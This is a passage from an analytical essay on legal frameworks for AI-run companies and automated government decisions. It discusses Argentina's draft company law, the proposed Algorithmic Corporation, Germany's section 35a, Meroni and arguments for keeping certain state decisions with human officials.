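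Burri's argument also requires a member state that permits such companies. Of the four countries in the 2017 study, only Germany is in the EU now that Britain has left, and an American LLC cannot claim the freedom of establishment. A company that could claim it would gain only the chance to compete for a city's bus contract, and would have no right to assess taxes, because the EU treaties exclude activities connected with official authority from this freedom.

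### Argentina's bill

Albania has given an AI system the title of minister, but the title does not allow it to own property or be sued. Argentina's government wants to write AI-run companies into law, and in May 2026 President Javier Milei sent Congress a bill to replace its 1972 company law. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* summarises Milei's argument in the *Financial Times* that AI systems which use independent judgement in unpredictable settings cannot operate without limited liability. He compared the reform to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and described a "non-human corporation" that could have human shareholders but would not need them.

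Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026) defines an "automated company" as one that does business through AI agents or autonomous algorithms and needs no human workers for ordinary operations. Such a company must include the word "Automatizada" in its name and pay for any damage from its own assets. It must still have at least one member, which can be another company, so The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) overstates the plan when it reports that AI agents could own a company with no shareholders.

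An automated company also needs an administrator, who must be either a human or a company that appoints one human to do the job. The administrator may let an AI system make decisions but must configure and supervise it, and remains liable. Liability depends on fault, so an injured person would have to show that the administrator configured or supervised the system badly.

The draft's more autonomous form is the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a company governed wholly or partly by software rules, often on a blockchain. It needs a human legal representative, and a promoter who sets it up. The promoter has unlimited liability, but only for the debts of forming and registering the DAO, and only until registration. The Next Web mentions this liability as one sign that humans remain responsible, but the promoter would not be liable if a registered DAO ran someone over. The representative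 is liable only for intentional harm, abuse of powers, or breaches of the law, the company's rules or its instructions.

Milei's critics have objections beyond unpaid damages. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal status would give AI agents access to financial, economic and political systems. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, wrote that they deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei replied that a defined legal category makes AI easier to regulate, since regulators would have a named structure to pursue. He has a point about identification, because a regulator cannot impose a fine if nobody can find the software's operator. But a fine deters a company only if the company has assets to lose, and registration does little to limit the political influence that worries Harari.

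Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June 2026, saying he saw no reason to think that non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). Objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). The debate stalled, then resumed in August. Later that month the government decided to amend the bill while it was still in the Senate, and El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the main change would concern automated companies. A separate bill in the lower house also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title.

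### The Algorithmic Corporation

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that when AI agents cause harm, it may be hard to tell which agent did it. One agent can make copies of itself, bring in agents built on other companies' models, and shut them all down before anyone investigates. The paper therefore proposes a new legal entity, the Algorithmic Corporation or "A-corp", which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own.

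An A-corp would act through a secure digital certificate, which its owners would give to an AI manager. The manager could pass limited permissions to other agents, such as authority to order spare parts up to a certain value. A contract without the certificate would not bind the company. Anyone holding a valid contract could trace it to the A-corp and from there to its human owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

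Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence AI systems directly, because owners will not see most of what their agents do. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If damages come out of the A-corp's assets, a capable AI manager has a reason to avoid causing harm, whether or not obeying the law is one of its goals. It also has a reason to give control only to agents that share its goals. A-corps that choose the wrong agents would run out of money and disappear.

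This reasoning suits a private firm better than a bus service. A city can't let its buses stop, so it would probably rescue an operator that ran out of money, and a manager that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. The certificate also fits contracts more easily than collisions, which involve no signature, so the law would need another rule to attribute the bus's driving to the company, perhaps based on who registered the vehicle. The proposal would also have to change before a city could use it, because a city is not a human owner.

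| | Who owns it | Humans it must have | Who pays for harm | Who controls its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern's memberless LLC | Nobody | None after the founder withdraws | The company | Nobody, unless the agreement names someone |
| Argentina's automated company | At least one person or company | An administrator, or a human whom a corporate administrator appoints | The company, and an administrator at fault | The members and the administrator |
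| Argentina's DAO | Identified holders of its shares or tokens | A legal representative | The company, and the representative in narrow cases | Whoever the software's rules allow |
| A-corp | Identifiable humans | Its owners | The company, and owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm | An AI manager, to which the owner first grants authority |

### A passenger is injured on the city's bus

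Suppose an American city follows all five of Bayern's steps. It founds an LLC, agrees to treat an AI system's output as the company's acts, gives the company some starting capital and withdraws from it. The company wins the contract for the city's bus routes, leases driverless buses and hires mechanics. One morning a bus brakes hard for no apparent reason, and a standing passenger injures her spine. A court sets her damages at $3 million.

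She can easily sue the company, because it has a name and a registered address and it sold her the ticket, but collecting the money is harder. The company's insurance pays up to $2 million, and the company has $300,000 in the bank. The leasing firm owns the buses, so she cannot have them sold. She is $700,000 short, and no owner has to make up the difference. Even if the city had remained a member, limited liability would normally protect it.

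For the rest, she needs a defendant who did something wrong. She could sue the manufacturer if the braking system was defective, or a contractor who installed a faulty update. She might argue that the city was negligent in choosing the system or in underfunding the company. Under Argentina's draft, she could also try to prove that the administrator supervised the software badly. Each claim requires evidence about how the software works, which may be hard to get.

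She would not necessarily recover more from a city transport department. Many American states cap the damages public bodies must pay, so she could be better off suing a separate company with good insurance. If the company has too few assets to cover claims, the city can require it to carry more insurance or can guarantee its debts. A guarantee, however, would leave taxpayers paying for decisions the city no longer controls.

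After the accident, the city wants the buses to brake more gently. The members of an ordinary company could order the change, but this company has no members, and nobody else has the power to amend the operating agreement. Bayern and colleagues recognised this danger and noted that blockchain organisations had already faced it when their built-in commands proved unwise. The city can still act from outside by changing the traffic rules, withholding its subsidy or cancelling the contract. These are crude ways to change how the buses brake, and cancelling the contract would interrupt the service.

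The AI system might fix the brakes itself or hire a programmer to do it. The programmer could then become the only person with real influence over the company, although company law gives programmers no formal role. Someone with access to the brakes might also have access to the maintenance budget and send the work to a friend's garage. A director who did this would breach their duties to the company, but a programmer's duties come mainly from a contract, which the company would have to enforce through the software the programmer had altered. The supplier of the underlying AI model could have similar influence.

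Suppose the city cancels the contract and seizes the depot. The company might sue, claiming that the city has violated its constitutional rights. Bayern and colleagues describe three ways a court could respond. It could hold that every legal entity has such rights, regardless of who or what controls it. It could hold that companies have rights only because people act through them, in which case this company has none. Or it could grant the rights a business needs, such as property, and refuse those with a more human character, such as free speech in elections. American companies may spend money independently on election campaigns, so a court that recognised every right would let the bus company use its fare income to campaign against a mayor who wants to close it.

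The company's public origin complicates the answer. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, must respect free speech as the government does, because the government had created it by a special law to serve public purposes and had kept the power to appoint most of its directors. The city's bus company has no directors or other city appointees. A court might therefore treat it as a private company, which would owe passengers no constitutional duties but could assert constitutional rights against the city. Judges might well reject that result, but the city would have to go to court against the company to find out.

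### What an ordinary municipal company already offers

A government could still have good reasons to want such an entity. A separate budget shows how much the buses cost and stops the city from spending fare income on other things. A separate company gives injured passengers and unpaid suppliers a clear defendant. It also limits political interference by making it harder for a mayor to freeze fares before an election or send a new route through a supporter's district.

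Cities already get most of the benefits of a separate legal entity from municipal companies, which they own and which human directors run. An AI-run entity differs only in having no human directors. This saves their salaries, but those are a small part of a bus operator's costs, and a municipal company can automate its driving and timetables just as well. The main gain is stronger protection from interference, because a mayor would have no director to pressure.

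Governments sometimes limit their own control in this way, most famously by making central banks independent. But a central bank has human governors who explain their decisions to the legislature, and the legislature can change the bank's mandate. A founder who permanently leaves a company must anticipate everything that could require a change. An AI bus operator instructed to maximise passenger numbers might do well for years, then cut the service to a village whose only shop has closed, just when its residents need the bus most. Voters would rightly expect someone to be able to overrule it.

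A separate company may also fall outside laws that apply to public bodies, such as those on access to official documents, public audits and competitive tendering. Which of these laws still apply depends on the country and usually on how much control the state keeps. This design reduces accountability because the city gives up all control, which weakens the best argument for treating the company as part of the state.

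### Limits on handing over public power

Long before AI, legal systems had to decide how far states could delegate public power to outside bodies. The EU's best-known rule on this comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). In the 1950s the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, contested its bill, and the Court of Justice annulled the decision ordering it to pay.

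The court held that an authority cannot delegate more power than it has, or free the recipient from duties that bind the authority, such as giving reasons. The authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can supervise their use against objective criteria, but not wide discretion over policy, because the recipient's choices would then replace its own, which "brings about an actual transfer of responsibility". The court applied the doctrine less strictly in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets regulator ban short selling (bets that a price will fall) in emergencies. The regulator was a public body, and EU legislation closely limited its power.

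*Meroni* governs delegation by EU institutions, so it would not bind a city that founds a bus company, but its reasoning is still a useful test for AI. Software that applies a fixed tax table has a clearly defined executive power, and an authority can check its results. An AI system that decides which taxpayers deserve leniency, working from a broad goal, has the kind of discretion that the court did not let the High Authority delegate. A memberless company does worst on this test, because nobody has the legal power to correct its instructions when supervision reveals a mistake.

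German law deals more directly with private persons who exercise public authority. A statute can entrust them with specific powers, which they use in their own name under state supervision. Engineers who certify that cars are roadworthy are one example. The constitution treats this as an exception, since civil servants should normally exercise such powers when the task is permanent. It also requires a chain of legitimacy that connects each exercise of public authority to the voters through parliament, ministers and the officials ministers can instruct.

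The Federal Constitutional Court tested these limits in 2012. Staff of a private-law company that ran a secure psychiatric hospital in Hesse had locked a patient in his room after an outburst, and he argued that only civil servants could do this. The court upheld the arrangement. A public body owned the company, which reduced the risk that commercial pressure would affect patients' treatment, and the state could still supervise the hospital and give it instructions.

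### Whether state ownership solves the problem

The Hesse case suggests that state ownership helps, and for buses it may be enough. Driving passengers involves no coercive power, so the rules on entrusting public authority hardly apply until the operator starts imposing official penalties. EU law even lets a city award a bus contract without competition to a company that it controls much as it controls its own departments. A company whose instructions nobody can change would not qualify, even if the city held all the shares.

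State ownership also keeps public duties in place. In 2011 the German court ruled on a protest ban at Frankfurt airport, whose operator was a company mostly owned by public shareholders. It held that fundamental rights bind such a company directly, as they bind the state. German courts also generally refuse to let publicly controlled companies claim fundamental rights against the state. A German version of the bus company would therefore have to respect its passengers' fundamental rights and would have little chance of invoking the constitution against the city.

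State ownership does much less to justify handing over coercive power. The objection in *Meroni* concerned how much the recipient could decide for itself, and state ownership of a company does not reduce the discretion of the AI system inside it. The German chain of legitimacy also depends on people who can give instructions and must answer for them. A state could meet both requirements by giving a tax company narrow powers and a human board that must follow the minister's orders. The company would then be a public agency that uses software, and its board could overrule the AI system, a power that Bayern's fifth step is designed to remove.

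## The case for automating fixed rules and keeping discretion with officials

*Meroni* distinguished clearly defined powers from wide discretion, and much European administrative law applies the same distinction to machines. A machine may make a decision only if the law fixes the result; otherwise, a human official must make it. This lets an agency automate routine cases and keep its staff for people whose circumstances need weighing.

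The rule had a practical basis because computers could follow instructions but could not exercise judgement. It also has a constitutional basis, because when a legislature leaves a choice open, it gives that choice to an official. AI has weakened the practical reason, so the rule depends more and more on the constitutional one.

### Germany's section 35a

Germany has had the clearest version of this division since 2017. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits automation for that kind of decision and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". The latter is the power to make an assessment that courts review only in part, such as an examiner's mark for an oral exam.

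Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, explain what lawmakers wanted the section to do. The section confirms that a fully automated decision can be a valid administrative decision. Some scholars had doubted this because no official forms an intention to issue it. The section also serves as a warning against automating unsuitable procedures, and it lets lawmakers, rather than agencies, decide which are suitable. A companion rule requires an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts a person has supplied, even if the automated procedure would miss them.

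Agencies have made little use of section 35a, with broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration among the few examples. Tax assessment has its own, looser rule, which allows automation unless something about a case requires an official to handle it.

Most scholars think that an automated decision without the necessary legal basis is unlawful but still takes effect unless someone challenges it. Because they class the breach as procedural, a court may uphold the decision if the error clearly made no difference to the result. A correctly calculated bill from a machine with no authority to send it could therefore stand. But if the machine exercised discretion, the fault also affects the substance of the decision, which may be void from the start.

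### France and Italy

In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council upheld a law allowing agencies to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. The agency must control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain to the people concerned, in detail and in terms they can understand, how the algorithm handled their case (as quoted in Ponce Solé, 2025, *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos*). Agencies therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and validation.

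The French test is whether the agency is in control, while the German test is whether the law leaves a choice. The Council reasoned that software takes no rule-making power from anyone when it applies criteria the agency set in advance. People affected have two main protections. A decision is void unless it states that an algorithm produced it, and anyone who appeals to the agency must get a new decision that does not rest on the algorithm alone.

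A language model does not revise its own rules once its developer has stopped training it, so it might pass the second half of the French test. It is less likely to pass the first half, because an agency can seldom explain in detail how such a model reached a result. The EU's Court of Justice set a similar limit in 2022 on the screening of air passengers. EU law required "predetermined" criteria, and the court held that this excluded self-learning systems that could change the criteria, or their weights, without human control.

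The Italian cases began with a school reform, under which the education ministry used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to posts. Some teachers ended up in distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they had wanted. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that such an algorithm is an administrative rule in mathematical form, so people must be able to learn how it works and judges must be able to review it fully. The court added that officials must exercise discretion themselves when they design the program, rather than leave it to the software.

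A second ruling, in December 2019, added that a human must be able to check, confirm or overrule the result, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. The teachers won both cases. Nobody could explain how the algorithm had allocated the posts, and the court treated this as enough to invalidate the procedure.

The December ruling makes it harder to cite Italy in support of the middle view. The court saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to rule-bound decisions. It doubted whether separating these from discretionary decisions still made sense, since every exercise of authority involves some checking and assessment. In a February 2020 ruling, which Ponce Solé quotes, it said only that algorithms are particularly useful for standardised procedures with verifiable data and no discretion. Italian law thus treats the absence of discretion as a sign that automation will work well, rather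 than as a condition for automating, as German law generally does.

### Ponce Solé's reserve of humanity

Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law in Barcelona, wants to turn the German condition into a general principle. He calls it the "reserve of humanity", by analogy with laws that reserve the exercise of public powers for civil servants.

Spanish lawyers have traditionally seen discretion as freedom to choose between options that are equally acceptable in law. Ponce Solé thinks officials are less free than that, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects a right to good administration. Under that right, he argues, they must weigh every relevant factor with due care, ignore irrelevant ones and look for the best result for the public.

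Fixed-rule software cannot meet this duty, because it settles in advance what an official should weigh in each case. English lawyers call this mistake "fettering" discretion. Systems that learn from data are more flexible, so Ponce Solé gives separate reasons for excluding them:

- **Empathy.** Good decisions require emotion as well as logic, a point he takes from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. Machines can imitate empathy but do not have it.
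- **Practical judgement.** People use what the philosopher Charles Peirce called abduction, which means forming a hypothesis to explain what they observe. An official who sees that a reliable claimant has missed three appointments may guess that she is in hospital. Ponce Solé holds that machines cannot reason in this way.
- **A hearing.** A human must consider what people say in their own defence and respond to it. He criticises the EU's travel-authorisation system for visa-free visitors because it offers an appeal after a refusal but no hearing before it.
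- **Reasons.** An authority must explain its decisions, which it cannot do if nobody understands the system.

The last two reasons also apply to rule-bound decisions. Someone whose tax bill was calculated from another person's income wants a hearing and an explanation too. The case for automating only rule-bound decisions therefore depends mainly on whether machines are capable of empathy and practical judgement.

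Ponce Solé finds partial support in the EU's AI Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that assists judges, and a recital in its explanatory preamble states that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". He reads the two together as an implied ban on fully automated judicial decisions. The list also includes AI that assists the authorities with asylum, visa and residence applications, but no similar recital covers administration. He thinks the same reasoning could apply there, since judges and officials both have to make assessments, but he accepts that the Act leaves a gap. In his view the Act is a minimum standard, so national law can fill the gap.

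He has drafted a statute for Spain that would do so. Human officials would make any decision that involves value judgements, unless a law made an exception and justified it. When an agency translated a statute into code, the code would count as a regulation, so the public could comment before it took effect. Some Spanish rules are already similar. Catalonia allows automation only for decisions that a program can make on objective criteria, and the Port of Barcelona requires that applicants be able to predict the result before they apply.

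### Where practice strains the line

Nešpor, Jareš and Klimentová (2026), in *AI and Public Administration*, argue that European governments are already blurring the principle that humans exercise public authority. They chose their examples to illustrate the problem and do not offer a systematic comparison.

Denmark's system for valuing homes is the strongest of these cases. Statistical models select 10 to 15 recent sales of similar properties, preferably nearby, and adjust the prices for market trends. They then allow for differences in size, age, building materials and access to transport, and apply the result to the home's floor area. People review only unusual features that the models have missed. The decision looks rule-bound, because the aim is to estimate the market value and nobody has discretion. But the models' estimates involve judgement, since two competent valuers could disagree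 about the same house and no one can look up the right answer.

The systems in the other three countries conflict less with the principle. Estonia's Bürokratt is a network of chatbots on government websites that began by giving information and now handles some simple transactions. Poland is building an assistant, based on a Polish language model, to explain procedures and find forms. The Czech tools are more limited still. A chatbot called Justína follows a fixed decision tree to answer questions about the company register, and another tool checks whether applicants for social benefits have uploaded the wrong document.

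None of these chatbots rules on anyone's rights, but they can still cause harm that a limit on automating decisions would not prevent. If a chatbot wrongly tells a mother that she does not qualify for a benefit, she may never apply, and a court will have no refusal to review.

Nešpor and colleagues still recommend something close to the middle view. They would begin full automation with standardised decisions that involve little discretion, and keep a narrow "reserve of humanity" for functions the state should not delegate. Each automated decision would need a clear legal basis, reasons tied to the person's file, records that allow it to be checked later, a right to human review and a named official who remains responsible. Most of these safeguards would be just as useful for discretionary decisions, so they offer little help in deciding which decisions to automate.

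### Expenses, illness and hardship

Three requests to a tax office illustrate the line between fixed rules and discretion. The examples assume that section 35a governs German tax offices, which actually follow their own code. In the first, the law lets an employee deduct "reasonable" travel expenses, and she claims €240 for a hotel room. The official has no discretion, because German lawyers would generally treat "reasonable" as a vague term with one correct application, which a court can fully review. As worded, section 35a would let a machine decide the claim if another law permitted automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give "prevailing public interest" as an example of a term that leads to a single lawful result but that algorithms cannot handle. Some scholars would read section 35a as excluding such terms, but its drafting history does not support that reading.

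Next, a self-employed electrician objects to her bill nine days late and sends a doctor's note about a back injury. German administrative law requires an authority to excuse a missed statutory deadline if the person was not at fault. This rule leaves no discretion either, but the official has to decide whether the injury really prevented her from writing, whether she could have asked someone else to do it, and whether to believe the note. Even rules that seem easy to automate raise such questions. If a supplement is limited to people who "live alone", an official has to decide whether an applicant whose partner stays four nights a week qualifies.

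Finally, the electrician asks the office to waive part of her debt because paying it would ruin her. Under the law, the office *may* do so. One official could lawfully waive half the debt and another could offer instalments, so section 35a would exclude full automation. But if the office nearly always grants relief to people with her income and savings, her request may be easier to automate than her excuse about the deadline. The line between fixed rules and discretion can therefore reserve a case for officials even when it is easier to automate than one left to a machine.

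### Turning discretion into rules

An agency can also make a discretionary decision work much like a fixed rule by writing guidelines. Suppose the tax office instructs its staff to waive debts below €500 for anyone on income support. German authorities must treat like cases alike, so once the office follows the guideline consistently, it can't easily depart from it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe automation under such guidelines as a borderline case. They add that automation may also be lawful where the circumstances leave only one acceptable result, but someone may first have to weigh the circumstances to discover that.

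In the 1960s the British government had discretion to give firms grants towards new equipment, and its policy was to refuse them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. In 1970 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that a ministry may adopt a firm policy without fettering its discretion, provided it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A computer could have applied the £25 limit, but an official was needed to consider an argument about cylinders that nobody had anticipated.

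By that reasoning, software may apply a guideline to discretionary decisions if people with unusual circumstances can still reach someone free to depart from it. The tax office could let its software grant relief to everyone who meets the guideline and send all other requests to an official, so that no refusal is automated. Applicants would lose some individual attention in routine cases but would be treated more equally, which matters given how widely American asylum judges differ when they decide for themselves. This design also moves discretion in routine cases from many front-line officials to the few who write the guideline, so the public needs to be able to see and challenge the guideline.

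### When machines can weigh circumstances

The main objection to drawing the line at discretion is that it reflects the limits of older software. German authorities still mostly use fixed-rule software, but a current language model can read the electrician's letter, compare the doctor's note with her work calendar, find that she issued invoices during the week she was supposedly unable to write, and draft questions about it. If the law limited machines to decisions they can make well, discretion would be a poor place to draw the line.

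Ponce Solé's claim that machines cannot reason by abduction is now less convincing for the same reason. AI agents that find and repair software faults have to guess at causes nobody has described to them, which is abduction. Empathy is harder to settle. A model may predict that losing her van would end the electrician's business without feeling anything about it. But many officials decide from files and never meet the applicant, and citizens have no right to an official who feels sorry for them. The law can require attention to how a decision will affect someone, and a machine might provide that.

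Austria may allow full automation even of decisions that involve discretion. A human must currently approve each decision, according to the explanatory notes to the government's first draft, Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen* (2026). The later bill, the Nationalrat's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert* (2026), would let authorities specify by regulation which matters to automate fully. A matter would qualify if the facts, the legal questions and the state of technology made it suitable, whether or not it involved discretion. The authority would have to test the system, understand sufficiently how it works, monitor it and be able to intervene. An objection within two weeks would automatically cancel the decision, and the authority could not automate the new one.

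That is a stronger remedy than section 35a offers, because the person does not have to go to court or prove an error. But it helps only people who realise within two weeks that something is wrong.

The digital-rights group epicenter.works opposed the bill in an open letter, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026). The group accepts automation for low-risk mass procedures that follow fixed rules, but objects to language models issuing decisions without a final human check. The government's own AI assistant had recently described the serving vice-chancellor as a former member of the government and invented a minister. In an annex, *AVG*, the group asks parliament to exclude by statute any matter that involves discretion or the weighing of evidence, such as asylum and social assistance. The bill was still before parliament in September 2026.

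The assistant's mistakes are good evidence against using that system for binding decisions today. They do not justify a permanent ban on automating such decisions, and the letter suggests that parliament could change the law once systems prove reliable. The letter's proposed exclusion is also wider than the one in section 35a. Because it includes the weighing of evidence, it would cover the electrician's late objection as well as her request for relief.

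### Ability and authority

Defenders of the line between fixed rules and discretion can reply that it depends on legal authority as well as ability. In the slides for *Some Considerations on the Relationship Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, Ponce Solé describes the exclusion of AI from discretionary decisions as resting on legal grounds, not technical ones. When a law says that an office may waive a debt, several results are lawful and none is the correct answer. Greater skill helps to predict the consequences of each, but it does not give anyone the right to choose. A minister's adviser may understand a case far better than the minister and still have no power to sign the decision.

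Coglianese and Lehr would answer that officials do choose, because they set the machine's goal. The Italian court's ruling of April 2019 rests on a similar idea. But for discretionary decisions, officials who write instructions precise enough to settle every case fetter their discretion, while those who tell a language model to consider all the circumstances and do what is fair leave the choice to the model. Guidelines that allow referral to a human official avoid the worst of both problems, since officials make the general choice in advance and someone can still make an exception.

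The argument from authority does not apply to the hotel bill or the late objection, where the law has already made the choice and the only task left is to apply it correctly. Ability should matter a great deal in such decisions, and section 35a is too permissive if it lets an unreliable system judge what is "reasonable" merely because the term leaves no discretion.

The other limit is that a legislature can change who has authority. Germany's parliament can pass a special law that departs from section 35a, and Ponce Solé's draft statute also allows exceptions. He sums up his position as "no automation without representation", which requires elected lawmakers to approve the delegation but leaves them free to do so. If a parliament openly authorised a well-tested system to grant hardship relief, defenders of the line between rules and discretion would have to accept the result or argue that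 parliament has no right to give some choices to a machine.

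## The case for reserving certain state functions for human beings

Some people believe that a parliament has no right to give certain decisions to a machine, however well the machine performs and however openly the parliament votes. They therefore need a reason that would hold even if machines made no mistakes. They usually argue that someone must answer for grave decisions, or that only human officials can act in the public's name.

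### Weizenbaum on wisdom and compassion

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Users confided in it, and Weizenbaum was appalled that some psychiatrists hoped similar programs could treat patients. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers should never make certain decisions, such as those a judge makes, because they lack wisdom and compassion. He thought a computer might become intelligent in some sense, but it would not have grown up among people, and its intelligence would remain alien to human problems.

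The argument that machines lack compassion has become harder to defend as a claim about performance. A current language model can write a thoughtful reply to a bereaved claimant. Weizenbaum would say that the model only imitates compassion, but a good imitation may be enough if the aim is a decision that takes proper account of the claimant's grief.

Wisdom is harder to test, because people disagree about which answer is wise. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) reports an experiment that gave four leading language models three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. When this meant pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley, all four models intervened more often than human participants. In the other two versions, which involved pushing a man off a bridge and withholding treatment from a patient, Anthropic's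 Claude was very hesitant to intervene, while the other three readily sacrificed one person for several. Developers give their models different moral outlooks and do not fully disclose them. An agency that lets a model make moral judgements therefore adopts an outlook its supplier chose. But human officials have undisclosed outlooks too, as the American asylum figures suggest, so the experiment does not prove that people are wiser.

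Weizenbaum also wrote that the limits on using computers depend on what computers ought to do, not on what they can do. This leaves room for a permanent ban, however well computers perform, but the ban still needs a justification.

### The non-delegable core

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, base their justification on accountability. They leave open whether machines decide as well as people and ask who can bear responsibility for the result. They use the term "non-delegable core" for decisions that a state cannot legitimately hand to a machine, and they identify these decisions by four criteria:

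- **Fundamental rights.** The decision affects rights whose violation no later remedy can adequately repair. Engin and colleagues take the list of such rights from existing constitutions and human rights law.
- **Coercive power.** The decision uses the state's power to compel people.
- **Irreversible consequences.** Nobody can undo the result.
- **Judgement that nobody can specify in advance.** The decision calls for moral judgement about particular circumstances, which no set of rules could fully anticipate.

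For these decisions, a human being must take part in the act of deciding. Supervising from a distance is not enough, and neither is human review afterwards. The argument for this requirement has five steps:

1. People who are subject to the state's authority must be able to hold someone to account for how it is used.
2. That person must be able to bear responsibility, which means that others can punish, remove or overrule them.
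3. An AI system can keep records for auditors to inspect, which makes it *answerable*. It cannot bear responsibility, so it is not *accountable*.
4. Authority must also pass in an unbroken chain from the voters to whoever makes the decision, and a chain that ends in a machine does not lead to anyone who can answer for it.
5. A human being must therefore make the decisions for which accountability matters most.

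Unlike Weizenbaum's argument from wisdom, this one would still hold if machines became wise. Engin and colleagues even think better machines make the problem worse. An official needs a good reason to overrule an accurate system, and will have one less often as the system becomes more accurate. Officials then start to accept whatever the system produces, which amounts to delegation even if they still sign the decisions. Engin and colleagues cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued unlawful welfare debts after the government gradually removed human checks.

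The prospect of punishment cannot be the only reason to want a human decision-maker. Sentencing is probably the function that most people would least like to hand over to a machine, yet judges are among the hardest officials to punish. In most democracies, nobody can sue a judge over a sentence, and the government cannot dismiss a judge for passing a wrong one. A higher court can overrule a judge's sentence, but it could overrule a machine's just as easily.

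The last step also has a gap. Engin and colleagues describe the traditional arrangement in which a minister answers to parliament for every decision of the department, including thousands the minister never sees. If ministers can answer for decisions by civil servants they have never met, perhaps they could also answer for a machine's decisions. Engin and colleagues can reply that under the traditional arrangement a human being considered each case, even if the minister did not. That is true, but it shows that they have two separate requirements, that someone answers for the decision and that someone has thought about it.

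It may be possible to hold someone accountable for a decision that no human made. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a register that ties every AI system to at least one identified legal person. Software would check each of the system's acts against the applicable legal rules, and the system's authority could be revoked. A citizen could use the register to find out whom to sue. But the legal person could be a company, and even a human who is responsible for a million of the system's decisions would not have considered any of them individually.

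The disagreement is therefore about the purpose of accountability. If the purpose is to compensate victims and give agencies a reason to be careful, a register could achieve much of it. But a defendant facing prison may also have a claim to a judge who has personally weighed the case and has to live with the decision, and a register cannot provide that.

### Three objections and the replies to them

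Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people wrote the rules, so decisions made under them are human decisions. Coglianese and Lehr's comparison of an algorithm to a thermometer relies on a similar idea. Engin and colleagues reply that the core consists of decisions for which nobody could write adequate rules in advance. Suppose a law requires a child protection agency to remove a child who would suffer serious harm at home. Its drafters could not have known about a father who has just started treatment or a grandmother who has moved in next door. If a machine weighs those facts, the machine makes the choice, and it would be misleading to credit the drafters with it.

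This reply succeeds for decisions of that kind but fails where the rule settles the result. If the law charges €50 for a late tax return, the legislature has effectively decided every case. The reply also gives no reason to reserve grave decisions for human beings when a rule fully specifies them. English law requires a life sentence for every adult convicted of murder. A machine could apply that rule without judgement, although the judge must still decide the minimum time in prison. Anyone who thinks a human being should still pronounce the life sentence needs an argument that does not depend on the limits of rules.

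The second objection is that another AI system could supervise the first. Engin and colleagues reply that this makes the chain longer without leading to a person who can bear responsibility. They are right, because a supervising system may catch errors, but it cannot resign or face a parliamentary inquiry. The A-corp proposal relies on the threat of losing company assets, which might deter harm but does not make an AI system accountable to the public. Still, the reply only rules out using AI supervisors in place of people. Engin and colleagues want machines to monitor other machines and alert officials to cases that need human judgement, because people cannot keep up with the volume.

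The third objection, which Engin and colleagues consider the strongest, is that good software can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this as a real gain, but reply that it improves the decisions without making anyone responsible for them.

That reply distinguishes accuracy from accountability, but it does not show that accountability should always take priority. Suppose a machine would wrongly jail 30 fewer defendants in every 1,000 than human judges do. Keeping the judges would give all 1,000 a decision-maker who can answer for the result, but 30 more of them would be wrongly jailed. Engin and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that a state fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve outcomes. They make an exception for the core, but they do not say how many additional errors the exception would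 justify.

A defender of reserved functions could argue that no improvement in results would justify delegating them to machines, just as most people would reject convicting defendants by lottery even if it reduced crime. But a good machine would consider the evidence, which a lottery ignores. The reply to the third objection is therefore incomplete unless human decision-making has value apart from its results.

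### Acting in the public's name

*Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (Dorfman and Harel 2024) argues that a decision by an AI algorithm cannot count as a public decision, meaning one made in the name of the public. A prison sentence is supposed to express the community's judgement that a person has done wrong. If nobody who can speak for the community has passed it, the community has not condemned the prisoner, even though the prisoner serves the same number of years.

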